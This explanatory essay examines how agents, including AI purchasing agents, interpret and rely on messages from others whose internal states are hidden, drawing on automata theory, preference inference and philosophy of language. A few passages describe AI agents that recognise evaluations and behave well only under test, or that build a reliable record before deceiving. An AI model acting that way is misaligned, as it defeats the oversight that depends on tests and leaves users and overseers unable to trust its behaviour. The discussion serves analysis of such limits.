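# Communication and trust between autonomous agents whose internal states are unknown

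## Opaque agents and the problem of relying on them

Communication between opaque agents is the exchange of messages among people, organisations or computer programs that do not know what causes one another's behaviour. The recipient of a message has to work out what it means and whether to act on it without examining the sender's internal states. Philosophers have studied this problem through theories of meaning and trust, sociologists by asking how social order arises, and computer scientists by trying to get programs from different makers to work together. Getting programs to work together has become more pressing as companies let AI systems buy, sell and negotiate for them.

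Suppose a shop uses a program, the buyer's agent, to order its stock. The buyer's agent asks a supplier's agent, which another firm built, to deliver 100 units. The supplier's agent answers "accept".

That answer could mean only that the request arrived in a readable form. It could also mean that the supplier has 100 units in its warehouse, that the supplier's firm now owes the shop a delivery, or that a lorry will turn up. If the buyer's agent stops looking for other suppliers, or sells the units on before they arrive, a wrong guess about what the answer meant will cost the shop money.

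*When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), from the industry association MACH Alliance, describes a prototype in which a retailer needs 100 more units of a tent. Four suppliers, each with its own agent, could fill the order. The retailer's buying agent first checks each supplier's cryptographic credentials. The supplier with the best prices in the directory fails this check, so the buying agent never contacts it and bargains only with the other three. They communicate over Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents on different platforms. The credentials show who the sender is and that it has authority to make commitments for its company, but not that the company will deliver the tents.

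Trade in which agents represent both buyer and seller is only beginning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes agents that already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, though people still represent the suppliers. According to *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, the software vendor Keelvar's account of its own market, supplier-side agents first bid in events run by buyer-side agents in December 2025.

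### Agents, autonomy and open systems

An agent is a person, organisation or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Many of the newest are programs built around a large language model, a system that produces text in response to instructions. Reid and colleagues identify such an agent by its repeated cycle of planning a step, acting with its available tools and observing the result. Some writers define agency much more broadly. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) requires only that no outside influence can fully determine an entity's behaviour, and his examples range from cells to door handles.

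The word "autonomy" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Reid and colleagues use it for how far an agent acts without human intervention, so an agent that often pauses for approval has little autonomy. Burgess uses it to mean that an agent controls its own internal resources and that no other agent can make it accept a message or carry out a request. In the tent prototype, the buying agent must wait for a person before it pays more than $9,100, which limits its autonomy in the first sense. It is still autonomous in the second sense towards suppliers, because none of them can order it to pay anything. The supplier's agent is just as independent of the buyer, however closely its own staff supervise it, so "accept" does not give the buyer control over what that agent does.

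Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what the others do or know. The system is open when agents from different makers can join and leave, and no one controls all of them. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, instead call a system open if its members' internal architectures are not publicly known, its members do not necessarily share a common measure of success, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. They note that others define openness by free entry and exit, but they do not use that criterion.

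The choice of definition matters in practice. A system of four rival suppliers on a fixed list would count as open for Artikis and Pitt, even though none of them ever leaves. If a single company starts and stops copies of its own program all day, agents enter and leave constantly, but few of them are strangers to each other. Recent work on AI agents tends to cover both conditions. *AEP* (2026), which proposes a way for privately owned agents to collaborate, assumes that they may join, leave or fail at any time, and that different owners may have given them different policies. Free entry adds another difficulty, because a newcomer has no history with anyone.

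The claim that nobody can predict the members' behaviour fits real markets better if it means that nobody can derive the supplier's next move from a specification. A buyer can still think delivery likely, and can be wrong about it. Taken strictly, the claim would end the inquiry, because a buyer with no idea what follows "accept" has no basis for any decision.

### Three kinds of opacity

An agent is opaque when its internal states and the causes of its actions are unknown to those who deal with it. These can be unknown for different reasons.

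An agent's internal states are often unknown because its owner withholds them. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-organisational opacity" when it occurs between firms. Neither firm can inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other's agent, and each keeps its logs and monitoring to itself. Some of this secrecy is deliberate and reasonable. The buying agent in the tent prototype may pay up to $94 a unit, and a supplier that knew this would have good reason to ask for that price. The programmers therefore wrote a test that blocks the software's release if a private number appears in an outgoing message. They caught one such number written as "9.168k", and once in full-width digits. This kind of opacity would end with disclosure, which a contract or an auditor can sometimes bring about.

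Disclosure may not be enough, because an agent's internals can be visible without anyone understanding them. If the supplier handed over its agent's entire code, including the billions of numbers that make up its language model, the buyer might still be unable to say why the agent accepted. The remedy would be better science or a simpler agent. Nickles, Rovatsos and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Empirical Semantics Approach to Communication Structure Learning and Usage* that describing an interaction through each participant's thoughts also becomes intractable when there are many agents, even for an observer who could look inside their heads. They attribute this to each participant's narrow view of the whole, so their argument applies more to a crowded marketplace than to one supplier with one inscrutable model.

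Opacity can also come from the evidence. An agent's internals are undetermined when everything the observer has is compatible with several accounts of how the agent works. Suppose the supplier has failed to deliver one order in five. Its agent might follow a fixed rule that puts larger customers first, its stock records might be faulty, or two separate programs, one of them careless, might be answering from the same address. A list of deliveries and failures alone fits all three explanations, though they would lead to different expectations about the next order.

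Burgess gives two reasons to expect such gaps. He argues that what looks like one agent may be several working together, and that an agent which is entirely deterministic inside will still look non-deterministic from outside. He bases the second claim on the sampling theorem from signal theory, which states that if a signal contains no frequency higher than B, an observer can reconstruct it completely from samples less than 1/(2B) apart. To follow another agent perfectly, an observer therefore has to observe it at about twice the rate at which it can act. Two equally capable agents cannot both do this. If their rates are r and s, r would have to be at least 2s and s at least 2r, so r would have to be at least 4r, which is impossible for any positive rate.

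The argument is looser than the theorem, since an agent's inner workings need not form a signal of limited frequency, and a computer can log every message. But even with a complete log of the messages from the supplier's agent, the buyer might not know whether a rule or a fault caused the missing fifth order.

### Learning and holding on

The buyer can form predictive or normative expectations about the supplier's agent, whichever kind of opacity it faces. A predictive expectation is a belief about what an agent will do, which the holder revises when it turns out wrong. If the 100 units do not come, for example, the buyer may think delivery from this supplier less likely next time. A normative expectation is a view of what an agent ought to do, which the holder keeps even when the agent fails to do it. The buyer may complain and maintain that the units were due, however often the supplier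 fails.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann based the distinction on these two responses to disappointment. His *A Sociological Theory of Law*, published in German in 1972 and in English as Luhmann (1985), devotes a section to it and uses "cognitive" for expectations that people revise when disappointed. In a 1992 lecture, translated as *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?*, Luhmann (2008) described norms as "contra-factual expectations", which people keep up when the facts go against them. On this view, someone who says that the supplier "ought" to deliver claims a right not to learn from its failure. He added that such expectations are themselves facts. A sociologist can find them by observing what people communicate, without first deciding whether the norm is good.

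An observer who cannot see the internal states of the agents in a market can still notice that late deliveries bring complaints and early ones do not.

A sensible buyer that orders 100 units can predict that 80 will arrive and still hold the supplier to 100. It needs both expectations. If it only learned from experience, it would lower its standard after every failure until even a supplier that never delivered met it. If it never revised its expectations, it would keep ordering from that supplier and objecting to each failure. *Expectation-oriented modeling*, by Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiss, combines the two in a formal framework that uses probabilistic and normative expectations to describe agents whose internals are unknown or partly known.

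### What the answer means, and whether to rely on it

Reliance is acting on the assumption that an agent will behave in a particular way. A buyer relies on a supplier when it stops looking for other sources and clears shelf space for the goods. Most accounts of trust require more than this, but reliance alone is enough to expose the buyer to loss. Burgess holds that whoever chooses to depend on another agent's promise takes on the risk that the agent will not keep it, and could have arranged a second source. This does not settle who should pay, since a contract can put the cost on the supplier, but the buyer will still be the one without stock.

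The buyer might know precisely what "accept" means and have no idea whether to rely on it. Suppose the two firms agree in writing that the word commits the supplier to put 100 units on the shop's loading dock. The supplier's agent may then send "accept" to three shops while it has stock for one, even though everyone understands the word. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), which sets out exact rules for how agents in one programming language process messages, states that the semantics does not determine how benevolent an agent will be or how far to trust beliefs acquired from others. Programmers have to handle both separately.

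The buyer might also have good grounds to rely on the supplier without knowing what "accept" means. If its records show that goods nearly always arrive within three days of an "accept" from this firm, it can plan its stock whether the word is a legal commitment or an automatic note that the order has reached the warehouse. Not knowing the meaning will matter when something unusual happens, for instance when the buyer wants to cancel and has to know whether a deal exists.

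A reliable agent can also seem unreliable because of what Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence, in which agents from different organisations use the same terms in different senses. A standard message format does not prevent this, because the sender and receiver can still interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently in practice. For example, a supplier's agent may count a unit as delivered when it leaves the warehouse, while the buyer's agent counts it when it reaches the shop. Each acts correctly on its own interpretation, so the discrepancy goes unnoticed until someone checks the stock.

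A buyer who knows what usually follows "accept" must still decide whether to rely on it, and that decision also depends on matters unrelated to the word, such as how much the buyer would lose if the goods didn't arrive. Suppose two shops agree about the message and the supplier, both put the chance of delivery at 95%, and could each place a backup order for $200. One would lose $1,000 if the goods didn't arrive, an expected loss of $50, so it should do without the backup. The other would lose $20,000, an expected loss of $1,000, so it should pay for the backup.

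### Expectations in place of minds

A traditional way to answer both questions is to refer to the sender's mental state. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* does this for KQML, an early language for messages between programs. It defines each type of message by the beliefs, desires and intentions that sender and receiver should have before and after it, though it presents these mental terms as only a way of viewing a program. Under such a definition, "accept" would mean, roughly, that the supplier's agent intends to deliver. If the buyer could confirm that intention, it would understand the answer and have a reason to rely on it. But the buyer cannot confirm an opaque agent's intention. Nickles and colleagues reject such definitions for open systems because nobody can impose or verify them there.

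Their alternative is that the meaning of a message lies in the consequences an observer can expect from it. More broadly, the proposal is that expectations about future behaviour can take the place usually given to knowledge of minds, both in understanding a message and in deciding whether to rely on its sender. The tent prototype gives this some support. A single negotiation ended at a price within policy and looked like a success. The spread of outcomes over 20 runs showed the programmers that a buying agent with no competing offer to point to settled at $91.88 on average and paid its full $94 limit three times. But the programmers could run their own agents as often as they liked, which a shop cannot do with a stranger's agent.

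The proposal still needs to be tested, and the supplier example contains some hard cases for it. A supplier that joined the market this morning has no record, so the buyer has to base its expectations on something else, perhaps the behaviour of other suppliers. A supplier with a long and excellent record may replace the model behind its agent overnight. Nickles and colleagues assume that sequences of events seen in the past will recur in similar contexts, but the buyer may not be able to tell that the context has changed.

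Deceit is even harder to explain if meaning is no more than expected consequences. Suppose a supplier's agent always answers "accept" and never delivers. Once the buyer has learned the pattern, it expects no delivery after "accept". On this view, the word from this supplier now means that there will be no delivery, and the supplier has told the truth every time. But the buyer will say that the supplier lied, which makes sense only if "accept" kept some meaning despite the supplier's conduct. Either a normative expectation, which survives disappointment, or the supplier's hidden intention could have preserved that meaning.

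## What behaviour can show about internal causes

A buyer who accuses the supplier's agent of lying is making a claim about what the agent intended. The buyer's only evidence is the agent's behaviour, which may fit more than one intention. The mathematician Edward Moore studied an abstract version of this problem in a 1956 paper on thought experiments with simple machines. He proved that experiments cannot always determine how a machine works internally, even when the machine is deterministic.

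Moore's "sequential machines" have a finite number of internal states, and a fixed table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. The output depends only on the current state. In a close variant, the Mealy machine, the output also depends on the input. Mealy machines are a better fit for an agent that answers requests, and Moore's results hold for them too. With either kind, the experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but never sees the states.

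Internal states matter because they let a machine respond to the same input differently at different times. The physicist Heinz von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, calls a machine "trivial" if it always gives the same output for the same input. One of his examples replaces each of the letters A, B, C and D with a letter from the same four, using each once. Anyone can find which of the 24 possible arrangements it uses by entering each letter once. In a non-trivial machine, earlier inputs change the internal state, so the letter A might produce B today and D tomorrow. A supplier's agent is non-trivial if its answer to one order depends on earlier orders.

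### Questions that destroy the evidence

Moore showed that an experimenter cannot always identify a machine's starting state, even when the experimenter could tell any two of its states apart. Suppose, for example, that the supplier's agent begins each day stocked, low or empty, and the buyer can ask it for 10 units or for 100. A stocked agent accepts either request, a low one accepts only the request for 10, and an empty one refuses both. After answering any request, the agent reserves its remaining stock and refuses all further requests until the next morning.

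If the buyer asks for 10 units and the agent says "yes", the agent was either stocked or low. Asking for 100 would have distinguished the two, but the agent will now refuse every request. If the buyer starts by asking for 100 and the agent says "no", the agent was either low or empty, and asking for 10 can no longer distinguish those. So the buyer can never establish that the agent began the day low.

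If the buyer had two copies of the agent in the same state, they could ask each one a different question. Moore called this a multiple experiment. The programmers of the tent prototype could do something similar, but a customer usually deals with a single agent whose state has already changed.

With other machines, a single experiment is enough to identify the starting state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example with three states and the inputs a and b. The machine outputs one digit in its starting state and another after each input. Entering a, a, b produces 0011, 0100 or 1000, one for each possible starting state.

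Moore also proved that if the experimenter knows the table and can tell any two states apart, some experiment always reveals the machine's final state. In the stock example, any request reveals it, because the agent always ends up empty. The buyer can then predict every answer for the rest of the day without knowing how the day began. The lost information matters to someone who wants to know whether the supplier could have sent 10 units that morning.

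### Machines that fit the same record

So far the experimenter has known the machine's table. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes and explains Moore's second theorem, which covers the case where the table is unknown. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machines would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell them apart. This is because a table worked out from finitely many observations might be the complete table of a small machine or only part of the table of a larger one.

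A machine with one state could deliver every order it receives. Another could have 101 states and advance one state after each order, delivering in the first 100 states and refusing in the last. After 100 orders, the two machines have identical records. The same construction works for a million orders, so no record is long enough to rule out a later refusal. Observation can therefore establish the minimum number of states a machine has, but never the maximum.

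Fields also concludes that no finite record can establish that a single system produced all of it. He imagines an observer who has only a Geiger counter. It gives the same reading for a cobalt source one metre away as for a caesium source with four times the activity two metres away, so someone could swap the sources without the observer noticing. A buyer who sees only answers from one network address is in a similar position if the supplier switches between two programs.

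An observer is in a much better position if it knows a limit on the number of states. A Mealy machine with n states, k inputs and m outputs has a table of nk entries. Each entry consists of one of n next states and one of m outputs, so there are nm ways to fill it and (nm)^(nk) possible tables. Four states, two inputs and two outputs give 8^8, or 16,777,216. Von Foerster's table for this case lists 256 ways of assigning outputs and 65,536 ways of assigning next states, which multiply to the same number.

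An experimenter comparing two machines with at most n states each does not need to test sequences longer than 2n − 1 inputs, because machines that ever behave differently will do so within that length. To prove this, we can pool the machines' states, giving at most 2n, and group those that give the same answer to every single input. We then split the groups according to their answers to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once an extra input splits no group, no longer sequence will split one either. Since there cannot be more than 2n groups, the splitting must end by the time the sequences are 2n − 1 inputs long.

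Suppose a machine has four states and accepts two possible inputs. An experimenter who can return it to its starting state could run all 2^7 = 128 sequences of seven inputs and would then know how it responds to a sequence of any length.

Von Foerster drew a much gloomier conclusion from the number of possible machines. His colleague W. Ross Ashby built one with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and asked some graduate students to find out overnight how it worked. They were still trying at six in the morning. Ashby later told them to give up, because there were 10^126 possibilities. The formula above gives 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19. That is still far too many to check one by one, but each output rules out a large share of them. If the students had known that the machine had four states and had been able to reset it, they could have determined its behaviour with 4^7 = 16,384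 runs of seven inputs. That is too many to do by hand in one night, but a computer could do them easily.

A buyer cannot reset the supplier's agent, and any realistic limit on the agent's number of states is too large to help. An agent with only 100 bits of memory can have 2^100 states, and the bound on the test's length is then about 2^101 inputs.

Even complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour would not reveal how it works inside. Calude and colleagues describe two ten-state machines that can match each other's answers to every sequence of inputs, although neither machine's internal moves can be mapped onto the other's. They also show that merging all states that respond identically produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique except for the names of its states. The real machine may be larger. For example, a supplier's program that alternates between two identical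 stock lists would look the same from outside as a program with one list.

### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

Buyers are more likely to ask what a supplier's agent is trying to achieve than to ask about its table of states. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. These methods search for a reward function that would explain what the agent does. A reward function gives each possible action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it.

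Agents do not always do what serves them best, so to infer an agent's reward function, an observer also needs an account of how the agent turns its preferences into actions, including its mistakes and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the agent's planner. If the planner is p, the reward function is R and the agent's whole pattern of behaviour is π, then p(R) = π. The observer can see only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

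Without further assumptions, any reward function fits the behaviour. For any reward function R, the observer can suppose that the agent's planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour π. For example, the supplier's agent might deliver out of habit, regardless of what it wanted.

More troublingly, even when an agent acts on its preferences, its behaviour cannot show whether it is choosing what it likes most or what it likes least. Suppose a reward function R gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An agent that perfectly maximises R will behave exactly as observed. So will an agent that perfectly minimises −R, which gives −1 to the observed action and 0 to every other action. Of two suppliers that always deliver, one might want to deliver and reliably do what it wants, while the other would prefer any other option and always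 picks the one it likes least. Watching them for longer will not help tell them apart, because they do the same thing in every situation.

A preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, gives little reason to reject the second supplier, although most people would dismiss it as absurd and look for a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction, so the programs for the sensible explanation and its opposite are nearly the same length.

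The preference for simplicity can even favour the wrong kind of explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The planner that ignores rewards comes close to this minimum because it needs little more than a description of what the agent does. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail, which might include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

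Some of these conclusions are more secure than others. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex than the crude ones. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and someone could design a language where they are long. But the problem of the reversed agent does not depend on the conjecture, and reversing a sign is short in any ordinary language.

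Many practical methods for inferring what an agent values from its behaviour assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βV), where V is the action's value to the agent and β is how consistently the agent favours better actions. If β and V both change sign, their product is the same, and so is the predicted behaviour. Because these methods also assume that β is positive, they infer that the agent likes what it usually does.

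It may be reasonable to assume that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions" (which are different from normative expectations). There is less reason to make the same assumptions about a new kind of agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers the assumption of optimal choice, with or without noise, unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

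An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, and an observer may know neither. A supplier's agent that refuses an order may want to save its stock for someone else, or it may wrongly believe that it has none. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that, for AI systems in general, an observer who is unsure of both has only the actions to go on, and many combinations of beliefs and goals will explain them. Some AI agents also write out their reasoning, but an observer has to decide whether that text reflects what caused the action.

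Whether a buyer needs to know what a supplier wants depends on what the buyer plans to do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy π completely and can predict every action. The supplier that wants to deliver and its perverse double are equally safe to order from, as long as neither changes. If their owners gave both a more capable planner and left their preferences alone, the first would go on delivering and the second would stop. A buyer also needs to know which one it has if it hopes to win the supplier over by giving it what it wants.

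### Prediction when the cause is unknown

An agent whose workings nobody can determine may still be predictable, though some such machines are not. In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, the sociologist Elena Esposito applies von Foerster's idea of non-trivial machines to algorithms that modify themselves as they learn. She describes these algorithms as fully determined by their construction but unpredictable to outside observers, because their answers to the same input change with their history.

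Von Foerster himself gives a counterexample, in a lecture he dedicated to Luhmann. If someone enters any positive number into a calculator and keeps pressing the square root key, the display soon settles at 1. An observer who sees a row of ones can confidently predict the next number, but cannot tell whether the calculator is taking square roots, fourth roots or tenth roots, since all of them lead to 1. Von Foerster concludes that an opaque machine becomes predictable once its outputs, fed back in as inputs, settle into a stable pattern, even though the pattern does not reveal what generates it.

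Steady behaviour may not survive a disturbance. If someone repeatedly presses the square root key on a calculator, a display of 0 stays at 0 and a display of 1 stays at 1. But changing the 0 to 0.0001 makes the display climb to 1, whereas a display moved slightly away from 1 returns to it. The undisturbed records don't show this difference. Likewise, a supplier's deliveries over a quiet year don't show whether it will keep delivering after a strike at the port.

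Uncertainty about the cause affects a forecast only where the possible causes lead to different behaviour. The supplier that fails to deliver one order in five may have a rule favouring larger customers, faulty stock records or two programs at one address. The buyer's forecast for the next order is the average of the chances of delivery under these three explanations, weighted by how likely the buyer thinks each one is. If each gives an ordinary order an 80% chance, the forecast is 80% whatever the weights, and the buyer can plan its stock without learning which explanation is true.

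Suppose a much larger shop orders on the same day. If the agent puts larger customers first, the chance of delivery might fall to zero, while under the other two explanations it stays at 80%. A buyer who gives the priority rule a probability of w should then put the chance of delivery at 0.8(1 − w), which is 72% if w is 0.1 and 16% if w is 0.8. The record of ordinary orders gives the buyer no help in estimating w, so in this case not knowing the cause leaves the buyer unsure how likely delivery is.

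To identify the cause, the buyer would have to rule out every rival explanation, including those that never affect the buyer. Predicting the next delivery only requires ruling out explanations that lead to different predictions about it, and even that may be unnecessary if the buyer would make the same decision either way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates the same point with someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. It may be unclear whether he believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the bedroom, but his colleagues can still predict that he will need someone to let him in.

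Moore's theorem shows a limit to this kind of confidence. Suppose one type of supplier will deliver every order, while another will deliver 100 and then stop. Before ordering from a supplier, a buyer thinks it is ten times as likely to be the first type as the second. Both types are certain to make the first 100 deliveries, so the odds afterwards are still ten to one, and the chance that the next order will fail is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The record may have ruled out many other types, such as suppliers that fail at random, but it could not distinguish between these two. W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke raised related doubts about whether a speaker's past use of a word settles what the speaker means by it.

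A preference for simple explanations helps somewhat, since a supplier that always delivers is simpler than one that delivers 100 orders and then stops. But the second rule is also simple, and a fraudulent supplier might have good reason to build up a record on small orders before defaulting on a large one. Fields stresses that Moore's theorem still allows anyone to build a model from observations and use it, as long as they don't treat the model as complete.

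If the rival explanations predict different behaviour on busy days, the buyer can also test them by placing a small order on a busy day, rather than waiting for more evidence. This works as long as the agent treats the test like any other order. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods for inferring goals usually assume that an agent's behaviour is stable and does not depend on how the observer collects the data. If an agent can recognise an evaluation and respond to it, a finite series of tests may fail to identify its goals. For example, a supplier's agent that recognises trial orders could fill all of them and still fail to fill real ones.

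An agent's behaviour in familiar environments may narrow the range of what it could do in new ones, even if it leaves several possibilities open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on that range in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that the agent's behaviour is guided by a world model, meaning an internal representation of how the environment works. That assumption is itself a claim about the agent's internal states, and a buyer would need some reason to believe it of a particular supplier.

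Another response is to define intention by behaviour instead of treating it as a hidden cause. In *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), Burgess defines intent as a persistent and coherent bias in behaviour, which appears as a stable pattern of probabilities over many observations. A buyer can then estimate a supplier's intent from its deliveries without determining whether it loves or hates delivering. But a supplier that delivers 100 orders and then stops also had a stable pattern for those 100 orders. Burgess's definition would count it as intending to deliver throughout that time, even if its programmer had instructed it, before the first order arrived, to stop after the hundredth. A buyer who discovered that instruction would say the supplier had meant to cheat all along.

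## Interpreting a speaker whose mind is hidden

A buyer who says that a supplier "meant to cheat" is talking about the supplier's plans. What the supplier meant by "accept" is a different question, but Grice (1957) argued in *Meaning* that the answer also depends on the speaker's intentions. If he was right, not knowing an agent's intentions makes its messages harder to understand as well as harder to trust. Other philosophers, notably W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, started instead from what an outsider can observe.

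### An intention for the hearer to recognise

Grice began by comparing spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and that of the bell nonnatural.

The distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning helps in interpreting the supplier that always answers "accept" and never delivers. A buyer who knows the pattern can treat the answer as a natural sign that no goods will come. The same answer can still have the nonnatural meaning that the goods will come, in which case it is false.

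Grice rejected a theory, which he attributed roughly to C. L. Stevenson, that explains a sign's meaning by its learned tendency to produce an attitude in hearers and to result from that attitude in speakers. People put on tail coats to go to a dance, so onlookers learn to expect a dance when they see a tail coat. But putting on a tail coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" in the way the bell on a bus means "the bus is full". Hearing that Jones is an athlete also tends to make people think he is tall, though "athlete" does not mean "tall". These examples also count against the proposal by Nickles and colleagues that a message means what observers have learned to expect after it. Experienced buyers may expect a mistake in the invoice after every "accept" from a certain supplier without thinking that "accept" means there will be a mistake.

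Grice developed his account of meaning through examples. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but does not mean anything by the handkerchief, because the detective is not supposed to notice the intention. An open intention isn't enough for meaning either. Herod openly shows Salome the head of John the Baptist so that she will believe John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever she thought Herod intended. A photograph of a man's wife with another man would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene informs him only if he realises that the artist meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling.

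Lecture notes from the University of Washington set out the resulting conditions, following a 1964 version by P. F. Strawson. A speaker means by an utterance that something is the case if and only if the speaker intends:

1. to make the hearer believe it;
2. the hearer to recognise that first intention; and
3. the hearer to base the belief on this recognition.

Strawson thought the list needed at least a fourth intention, that the hearer should recognise the second one. None of these intentions requires the speaker to be honest. A supplier with an empty warehouse can have all of them when it answers "accept", and its answer will then mean that the goods are coming.

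Grice also required the hearer to have some control over the response. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as an attempt to make him blush. Grice denied that the grunt would mean anything, because recognising the intention would cause the blush without giving the man a reason for it. Messages between simple programs may fail this test. If the buyer's software reserves shelf space whenever it receives the characters "accept", it has not recognised anyone's intention. But Grice accepted that a red traffic light meant the traffic was to stop, although he found it unnatural to say that anyone meant this by the light. He thought such cases still involved some reference to somebody's intentions. The "accept" of a simple program might similarly get its meaning from the firm that set it up.

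Hearers can apply this account without direct access to the speaker's mind. Grice thought we judge what people intend by their words much as we judge what they intend by other actions. We presume that they mean what others normally convey by the same words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise, and we use the context to settle doubtful cases. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. So a buyer can presume that a supplier's agent means by "accept" what suppliers usually mean by it. This presumption helps the buyer decide which intention the agent has, but not whether it has intentions at all.

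### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether something private could give a word its meaning. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined that everyone has a box with something in it called a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein argued that if the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, they are not using it to name the thing in the box.

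Two suppliers' agents might have very different internal states when they answer "accept". If they use the word in the same way, buyers can understand both without knowing about the difference.

The example does not show that the boxes are empty or that private states have no effects. Wittgenstein was discussing sensations such as pain, and he denied claiming that there were none. The people in his story talk the same way whatever their boxes contain, but a supplier that intends to deliver is likely to behave differently from one that does not. The buyer therefore has reason to care about the supplier's intention, even if the meaning of "accept" does not depend on it.

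### Quine's linguist

Quine (1960) argued in *Word and Object* that people have to learn language entirely from publicly available cues. He concluded that there is no reason to look for meanings beyond people's dispositions to respond to what everyone can observe. To show what this implies, he described a linguist who has to translate a completely unknown language without an interpreter.

A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this corresponds to "Rabbit". The next time he sees a rabbit, he says "Gavagai" and watches for agreement, though he also has to guess how the locals show it. He gradually collects sentences whose use depends on what everyone present can see. He can find likely words for "and" and "not" by comparing when people agree to a compound sentence with when they agree to its parts. He then cuts other sentences into words, pairs these with English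 words, and revises the pairs when conversations go wrong.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1990) judged a translation manual by whether it led to smooth conversation, predictable reactions and plausible testimony. He held that the only plain facts were how fluently people conversed and how effectively they negotiated with the manual's help. A buyer could learn what a supplier's agent means by "accept" in the same way, by sending orders of various sizes and noting what the agent answers and does next.

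Speakers' observable behavior does not settle what their word "gavagai" refers to. It could refer to rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life or undetached rabbit parts, because anyone who sees one of these also sees the others. Quine called this the indeterminacy of reference. His better-known thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, concerns whole sentences. Two linguists could write translation manuals that fit everything the speakers say and do equally well, yet each could reject some of the other's translations. Quine thought neither linguist need be mistaken, because there is nothing more to meaning than observers can learn from what people say and do.

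Quine admitted that a real example of two rival translation manuals was unlikely, since nobody will complete a radical translation of the same language twice, so the philosopher Gerald Massey devised an artificial one. One of his manuals rests on the usual assumption that people affirm the sentences they volunteer. The other gives every sentence the opposite meaning, swapping "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats people as denying what they volunteer. Under the second manual, a supplier that writes "we will deliver" is denying that it will not deliver, which amounts to the same thing. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, which reliably chooses what it likes least. Quine thought the example was weaker because it reversed the translator's usual assumption for no reason.

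Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria leave out much of the evidence relevant to choosing between manuals, so the indeterminacy does not follow from them. Quine would not have accepted the supplier's code as such evidence. He compared speakers to bushes that a gardener has trimmed to the same shape, although the branches inside are completely different, and he thought only the shape mattered to meaning.

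A shop's buyer who orders tents may not know whether the supplier's "accept" confirms a deal or only the receipt of the order. The supplier's reaction to a cancellation could settle that doubt. Quine's indeterminacy of translation concerns translations of "accept" that agree about everything the supplier will ever do. The buyer need not worry about it, because the shop gets the same tents under either translation.

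Quine's reliance on empathy is a more serious difficulty. His linguist imagines himself in the speaker's position and assumes that the speaker thinks much as he does until the evidence suggests otherwise. Quine conceded that the linguist therefore imposes about as much as he discovers. The philosopher Jim Hopkins discusses Wittgenstein's related remark that we interpret an unknown language by referring to the common behaviour of mankind. A supplier's agent may write fluent English without sharing much of that behaviour.

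### Separating meaning from belief

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, Davidson's "radical interpreter" tries to say when a speaker's sentences are true, rather than translating them into another language. The interpreter first notices that someone holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit. After many similar observations, she concludes that speakers of the language hold the sentence true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them. She takes this as support for the claim that "Gavagai" is true under just those conditions. This claim must fit a theory of the whole language, in which the same words contribute to the meaning of many sentences.

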